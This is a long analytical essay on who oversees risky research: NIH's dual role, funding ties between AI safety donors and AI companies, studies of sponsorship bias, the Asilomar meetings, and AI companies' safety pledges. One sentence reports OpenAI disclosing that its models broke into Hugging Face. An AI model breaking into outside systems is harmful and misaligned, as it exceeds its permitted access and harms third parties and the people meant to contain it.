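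When that pressure was weaker, NIH tended to give its grant holders the benefit of the doubt. It decided for itself that the Wuhan coronavirus grant fell outside the 2017 rules, and it sent very few proposals for special review. Bloomfield concludes that NIH has been good at choosing projects and writing rules, but weak at noticing when researchers have too much freedom and at enforcing its own requirements.

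Mild rules are sometimes the right ones. NIH's experts understood the reassuring evidence about *E. coli* K-12 and eventually relaxed the guidelines in response. A regulator with no stake in discoveries might have kept the old rules for decades, since it would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a new drug.

### Should a separate agency oversee the research?

In 1977, Science for the People complained that NIH, as both funder and regulator of research, resembled the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress had already abolished that commission and given reactor licensing to a separate agency, but it has never separated the two roles for biology.

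Covid-19 revived the complaint. At a 2024 hearing with NIH's principal deputy director, the House Select Subcommittee on the pandemic criticised how the agency both awarded grants and oversaw them, pointing to the Wuhan grant. The inquiry was politically charged, but less partisan critics have also found problems. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the health department reviews the risks of research it funds or conducts but does not always tell the public what it found. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the auditor's recommendation to publish more.

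GAO has also asked for a single federal body to evaluate the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones. No such body existed by December 2025. This matters because a funder can judge the danger of the projects it pays for but may know nothing about other projects.

Reason (2025) pointed out that only Congress could set up oversight independent of the department that pays for the research. Senator Rand Paul has a bill to do this. In *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved by Senate Homeland* (2025), his office describes a board with an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The scientists and the biosafety expert would come from outside government. No agency could fund high-risk research without a majority vote of the board, which could also demand classified records. A Senate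 committee, whose senior Democrat is a co-sponsor, approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, lists no action on it since September 2025.

The review board in the July 2026 policy is a weaker version of the same idea. The board must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It must also provide its members' names, but the policy does not say that they will be made public, so the board could be as anonymous as the 2017 committee. The funding agencies set up the board, and it only makes recommendations to them.

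Taking decisions away from NIH would not necessarily take them away from politics. Under the 2024 version of Paul's bill, the president would have appointed the panel, according to Undark. A president who can make scientists follow safety rules by threatening their grants can use the same threat to make them follow orders unrelated to safety. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Ginexi (2026) counted at least 5,468 NIH grants that the government had terminated or suspended by April 2026. Courts had ordered it to restore some of them, but more than $450 million was still missing. Ginexi was opposing a proposed rule that would let political appointees cancel any grant at any time without giving a reason.

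Bloomfield would leave most oversight with NIH and bring in a stricter agency in three situations: when serious errors are hard to spot, when academic incentives clash strongly with the public interest, or when a mistake would be disastrous. Experiments that could create a pandemic virus meet at least the last condition, and only about a dozen laboratories do the riskiest ones, so a small independent agency could oversee them. Ordinary gene cloning meets none of the conditions, and moving all of biology to a new regulator would add a lot of paperwork while improving safety very little.

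### Nobody can cut off an AI company's grant

Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of NIH. Their investors could insist on safety precautions, but most of them invested in the hope of rapid growth. A customer who dislikes how a company trains its models can only move to a rival, which may be no better. The federal government is also a small customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, in a year when OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion. The government could attach conditions to university grants for AI research, but hardly any professor can afford to train a frontier model, so the conditions would not reach the companies that do.

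The closest thing AI companies have to a single source of support is the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Nvidia earns more when its customers train more models. The companies' backers and suppliers therefore have at least as much reason as NIH to want mild limits. None of them has NIH's combination of money, expertise and public duty, so anyone who wants to bind every company has to persuade a legislature.

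According to Grace, Paul Berg believed that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on concerns about their research before companies have a stake in it. For AI, it may already have been too late for that when the first large gift for AI safety arrived in 2015, because Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

### The donors who pay for AI safety

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. In an open letter, the institute had called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but had not asked anyone to slow down. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Much of the money came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy added more than $1 million. In December Musk helped found OpenAI, so within a year he was funding both research on the dangers of AI and a new laboratory to build it.

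Musk's money is a poor explanation for the institute's 2023 pause letter, even though he signed it, because the institute no longer needed his funding. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it tokens worth about $665 million on paper at the time.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, became the largest regular donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given more than $5 billion through their own foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient has given away $7 billion in all and expects to give about $2 billion in 2026 (Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of this goes to global health and farm animal welfare, so its spending on AI is far smaller.

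Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose grants are meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists among his priorities speed limits, liability laws, off-switches and committees that can veto AI projects. It also describes a fund announced in 2026 whose first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. A new organisation in this field may look independent but still depend on the same two or three people for funding.

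These donors have close ties to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, and went to work there in 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz later moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle, which removes much of his personal gain, but the amount he can give away still depends on Anthropic's success.

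The ties are about to become much stronger. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10 per cent a year would mean $37 billion, about 18 times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money.

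The estimate depends on share prices, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. The news site TNW also notes that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has been repeating a forecast that his own organisation expects to benefit from most. But even a tenth of the money would change the field. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a campaign slowed the companies down, their shares might fall, and the campaign's donors would have less to give.

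### What employees would lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's employees signed the July 2026 statement about four months before their company sold shares to the public. Saying that the company's product might become too dangerous to control could have hurt that sale.

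If a slowdown reduced the value of an employee's $4 million in shares by 10 per cent, the employee would lose $400,000, far more than Paul Berg lost by postponing an experiment. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. After the same fall, a founder with $10 billion would keep $200 million less and give $800 million less to charity, possibly including charities that work on AI safety.

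The loss might be smaller, or might not happen. If a law slowed every company equally, the leaders would keep their lead and could spend less on competing with each other. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own delay in November. The statement also asked only for tools that might be used later, so signing it put very little at risk immediately. The shareholdings are good evidence that the signatories were not trying to make money from alarm, but they don't show that many would accept a large loss.

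### Did the money manufacture the concern?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics such as David Sacks have since accused the AI safety movement of using money like this to create a scare. On this view, the same few donors pay for the researchers who describe the danger, the surveys that find experts worried about it and the advisers who draft the laws. A legislator who hears from all of them may think they reached their conclusions independently.

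The objection has some merit. AI Impacts, which ran the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions, has received money from Open Philanthropy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Grace's study of Asilomar, later received millions of dollars from the same funder. However, Grace chose her questions after asking Berger, who already worked for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, what made AI safety work look unpromising to him.

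Pew Research Center, which has its own funding, found similar worries without this money. Most of the experts in its 2024 survey feared too little regulation more than too much. The opponents of strict regulation are also well funded, as the spending on the 2026 elections showed. If donations could make AI researchers worried, the companies that employ so many of them should have been able to make them confident.

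The donors' ties are more likely to weaken the requests. A foundation that expects billions of dollars from Anthropic's staff has a reason to prefer testing and waiting periods to a long halt, and it might hesitate to support a group that wants to close Anthropic down. The same incentive led NIH to favour mild rules, and it deserves more attention than the accusation that the donors invented the danger.

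### What studies of funding have found

In medicine, researchers have repeatedly tested whether funding predicts conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about 34 per cent more often, and the usual measures of quality did not explain the gap. A company can run a trial properly and still choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or publish only the trials that went well.

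The gap can be much wider when researchers interpret a disputed body of evidence. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry ties predicted an article's conclusion even after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, their topics and whether they were peer reviewed.

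Two further studies measure something closer to policy positions. Henry Stelfox and colleagues (1998) collected 70 articles from a dispute over the safety of a class of blood pressure drugs and asked the authors about their finances. Of the authors who supported the drugs, 96 per cent had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60 per cent of neutral authors and 37 per cent of critics. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp (2022) used software to measure the tone of about 1,700 reports from university energy centres. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on that funding were more neutral about gas.

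None of these comparisons shows that money changed anyone's mind. A drug company may hire doctors who already like its drugs. But a funder can distort a debate just by choosing whom to pay. Suppose 100 researchers each write one article a year about AI, and 20 of them are alarmed. If a donor pays those 20 to work on the subject full time and they each write five articles a year, alarmed articles rise from 20 per cent of the total to 56 per cent, although nobody has changed their view.

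The medical findings apply most directly to research that AI companies pay for. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) looked at AI professors at four leading universities and found that, of those whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper did not test whether the money affected the professors' conclusions, but a company that sells AI gains from research that finds AI safe, much as a drug company gains from research that finds its drug safe.

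The findings apply less well to philanthropists, who have no product that sells better when people are frightened. But donors can still prefer to hear that they chose an important cause, and researchers who want another grant will know this. A proper test would record what AI researchers believed before anyone funded them, then compare how the views of funded and unfunded researchers changed. Nobody appears to have done this. Until someone does, the number of warnings from groups that share a donor is weak evidence of how many experts are worried, and a warning from someone without ties to that donor should count for more.

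## How names and reputations were used

A scientist who asks for limits may give up experiments or money but gain a reputation for responsibility. Paul Berg lost some time by postponing his own experiment and calling for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, and for decades afterwards people treated him as an authority on how scientists should govern themselves. He could hardly have foreseen this in 1971, but everyone who has followed his example since has known that they could gain such a reputation.

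The most obvious benefit of a good reputation is public trust. The National Library of Medicine thinks the biologists did much to calm the public by dealing responsibly with the possible dangers. A good reputation can also help people get a hearing from those writing rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a set of proposals to the United Nations, introduced the institute as the creator of one of the earliest sets of AI governance tools. A company may gain recruits and customers as well. Because these benefits go to whoever looks responsible, people have a reason to associate themselves with someone else's good reputation.

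### Climate engineers at Asilomar

"Asilomar" became shorthand for scientists governing themselves well. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely defines an Asilomar as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they have met to sort out the issues. Most later meetings that used the name don't fit this definition.

In March 2010 more than 175 people from fifteen countries met at the same conference centre to discuss climate engineering, with Berg as honorary chair. Margaret Leinen, who ran the non-profit that sponsored the meeting, the Climate Response Fund, writes in *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (2011) that it "consciously drew on the example" of 1975. The guests included philosophers, historians, environmental groups and opponents of climate engineering, a much wider range than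 in 1975. But in its statement the organising committee asked for more research. It later proposed five principles, including openness and public consultation. Greely counts the meeting as a second Asilomar, although as far as he could tell it did not call for a moratorium.

The sponsor's motives caused more controversy than the principles. KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens* reported that the sponsoring fund had ties to Climos, a geoengineering company in San Francisco. Ken Caldeira, a prominent climate scientist, stayed away. He said in an email exchange (Caldeira and Leinen, 2010, *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*) that he had no fundamental problem with the meeting itself, but objected that the fund seemed to be using the participants' credibility to legitimise itself and raise money.

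As the conference opened, the fund's board promised never to pay for field experiments, a promise that reportedly reassured some scientists. The promise made it harder for the fund to profit from rules that would make such experiments respectable, but it could not resolve whether the people at the conference were the right ones to write those rules.

### Twenty-three principles for AI

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar in January 2017, by invitation only. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 160 people, including Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Google co-founder Larry Page, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. A few guests came from civil liberties and human rights groups, but the companies that would have to follow any rules were very well represented.

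The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the group wrote its principles. The institute compiled a draft from existing reports and revised it after surveying the guests. Small groups then reworked it at the meeting, and a final survey determined which principles were kept. Each of the 23 kept had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

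A threshold that high favours sentences that hardly anyone could object to. The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under the twenty-second, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but nobody specified what would count as strict or who would check.

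Near-unanimous support also hid disagreement. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and accepted the one against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. But he said the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he was more worried about lost jobs and terrorists.

More than 5,000 people eventually signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that California's legislature also endorsed them, with a unanimous vote in the state senate. A California State Assembly analysis of a later, almost identical measure says it would "express continued support". This support imposes no duties on companies. The principles did influence later lists of AI principles, and the 2023 pause letter cited them.

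It is hard to find a company that changed its plans because of the Asilomar AI Principles. Amodei sat on a panel about improving the chances of a good outcome at the 2017 meeting that produced them. By November 2026 he was asking for a law to control AI that helps to build its successors. Such a law would probably not have been necessary if the twenty-second principle, which called for strict controls on self-improving AI, had worked.

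### The fiftieth anniversary

The organisers of the February 2025 anniversary meeting knew that the 1975 conference had critics. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, told the opening session that people remember the original conference as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid regulation. Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that more than 300 people attended the anniversary meeting, including students, regulators, social scientists and artists. The agenda included biological weapons, which had not been on the agenda in 1975.

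The meeting ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants wrote 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The low threshold let small groups make specific proposals, but nobody could present any of them as the view of the whole meeting.

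Participants broadly agreed on opposing biological weapons and mirror life, but not on research with dangerous pathogens. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky virus research, calls this cowardice in *Spineless. Again*. He points out that mirror bacteria are perhaps a decade away, while altered flu viruses are already in laboratory freezers. He is right that it is easier to agree on limits to work that hardly anyone is doing.

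Fear for the field's standing may also have made people cautious. Paul Friedrichs, who had run the White House pandemic office under President Biden, mentioned the Trump administration's cuts to science and implored those drafting statements to "highlight the promise of these technologies". In 1975 scientists had instead tried to protect their reputation by showing that they took the risks seriously.

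### Closed meetings and workable rules

Forty-nine organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement rejecting the anniversary meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) adds that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but did not get in. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food and signed the statement. But the organisers did admit some opponents. In *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025), Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, describes attending on a grant.

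Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that at meetings like these, the people who build a technology decide which questions matter, and everyone else can only react to the answers. A wider guest list would not satisfy them. They wrongly put attendance at the 2017 meeting at more than 1,000 and say that Meredith Whittaker, a leading critic of the AI industry, was absent, though Conn's list includes her. Their main complaint doesn't depend on these details. Schäfer and Low (2014) raise a similar problem for climate engineering in *Asilomar moments*, where they argue that even an outdoor test too small to do damage raises concerns that a technical safety review would miss.

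Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence in the short run but has eventually bred distrust. That distrust has some basis. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, describing it in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". The wish to forestall outside control therefore predated the lawyers' warnings that frightened participants at the conference.

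The best reply is that the 1975 meeting produced rules that worked. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) notes that the meeting's safety protocols influenced government regulation and remain influential. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had raised the alarm, not politicians, religious groups or journalists. He was defending his own conference, but Congress never passed a law of its own. Outsiders could write sensible rules too, as the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did, though it started from the scientists' rules.

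The virologist Michael Imperiale takes a position between the two. He told NPR that it was appropriate for experts to handle the problem in 1975, when very few people did the work. Now that the tools are cheap and widespread, he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward.

The defence also applies only to 1975, when NIH immediately put the participants' statement into force. Later organisers copied the location and format, but none had a funder ready to enforce what the participants agreed.

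### How "gain of function" spread

The term "gain of function" was a disadvantage for virologists. Geneticists had long used it for a mutation that gives a gene a new or stronger activity. Taken literally, it covers bacteria that make human insulin, or a vaccine virus that manufacturers have adapted to grow better in eggs. After the 2011 ferret experiments, people began to use it to mean making viruses more dangerous, and the government adopted it for the 2014 funding pause.

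The researchers who paused their work in 2012 used a more exact description than "gain of function". They promised to do no research leading to H5N1 viruses better able to spread among mammals. This wording was too long for a headline, but it identified the danger, while "gain of function" means only that something can do more than before.

Officials tried to narrow the phrase "gain-of-function research". In 2016 the federal biosecurity board wrote about "gain-of-function research of concern", and the 2017 rules used "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Neither term caught on with the public. The 2025 executive order returned to the old phrase as "dangerous gain-of-function research", and its definition covered work on drug-resistant tuberculosis.

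Confusion over the term "gain of function" hurt virologists. Scientists whose experiments could not have started a pandemic lost time and grants. When Anthony Fauci denied in the Senate that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, his answer was defensible under the official definition, but it could sound like a lie to viewers who knew only the ordinary meaning.

People on both sides have stretched the term "gain-of-function". Some virologists defended gain-of-function research by pointing to vaccines, which made it harder to discuss the few experiments that worried people. Stevens and Newman apply the term to Berg's 1971 plan, forty years before the dispute over flu. Wain-Hobson prefers "GOF 2.0" for the creation of new human viruses and thinks anyone could write a proper definition on the back of an envelope. The government has written at least four definitions since 2014, which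 suggests that the task is harder than he thinks. Ian Lipkin, who signed both of the rival statements in 2014, was still asking for "a better definition of pathogens of concern" at the anniversary meeting.

### Race to the Top

Anthropic has tried to use a reputation for safety to influence its competitors. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined because of something responsible the company does, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

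Suppose two companies want the same 100 researchers, and 20 of them will work only for a company that lets outsiders test its models. If one company allows the tests, it can recruit from all 100, while its rival can recruit from only 80. The rival can become able to recruit the other 20 by allowing the tests too. The first company then loses its hiring advantage, but outsiders test both companies' models, which was the purpose.

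The weakness of this strategy is that it rewards companies for what recruits can see. A company can easily publish a safety policy, and a candidate can read it before an interview. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. Few outsiders knew at the time, so the decision put no pressure on anyone to do the same. Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

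Some evidence on hiring supports him. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But Anthropic was a smaller company whose shares were rising fast, so safety may explain only part of the difference.

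AI companies have copied some of their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since the British government had also been pressing companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Companies can also copy each other's weaker standards. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

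### Are the warnings advertising?

An AI company that warns about the power of its next model is also telling customers how capable the model will be, so the warning may help sales, unlike a carmaker's warning about its brakes. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made a similar criticism of the 2023 pause letter. According to Blue and Hogan's summary, the criticism was that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversell the systems and draw attention away from the companies responsible for them.

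In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company may have been sincere, but its warning made a fairly weak model famous.

A company's warning can be good advertising and still be true, so the company's admissions are a better guide to whether to believe it than the publicity it brings. A company gives up nothing by predicting that future AI will be immensely powerful, and the prediction may please its investors. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face is very hard to explain as marketing, because customers learned from it that the company had failed to contain its own product. A company also loses sales by withholding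 a finished model, though it can recover some by offering the model to a few selected clients.

### Promises that became expensive

A reputation for caution can also restrain the company that has it. Suppose 2,000 researchers each accept $100,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because they trust their employer to be careful. Their trust is worth $200 million a year to the company, so it would be foolish to lose it for a gain of $50 million. The reputation is much less protection if breaking a promise would bring in $5 billion, unless so many researchers would leave that the company could no longer earn that money.

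OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligent AI was a poor test of this, because outsiders could not check whether the company kept it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team assigned to the work had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders left. The company lost some well-known researchers, one of them to a direct competitor, but its business kept growing.

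On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 safety policy, which was to stop training more dangerous models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version called for a delay only if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

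Two days later Amodei refused a Pentagon demand to lift Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon was also threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Over the following days Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. This is some evidence that a reputation for principle attracts customers, though the dispute also gave Anthropic enormous publicity and concerned surveillance and weapons more than catastrophic accidents.

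Anthropic could defend the February policy change to people who cared about safety by arguing that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped. It had no comparable excuse for helping with mass surveillance. This difference may matter more than the size of the sacrifice in explaining why it dropped one promise and kept the other, since keeping either could have been very expensive. If so, a reputation for safety makes a company keep the promises that its own staff would not forgive it for breaking, but is much less reliable when the company can persuade them that breaking one is safer.
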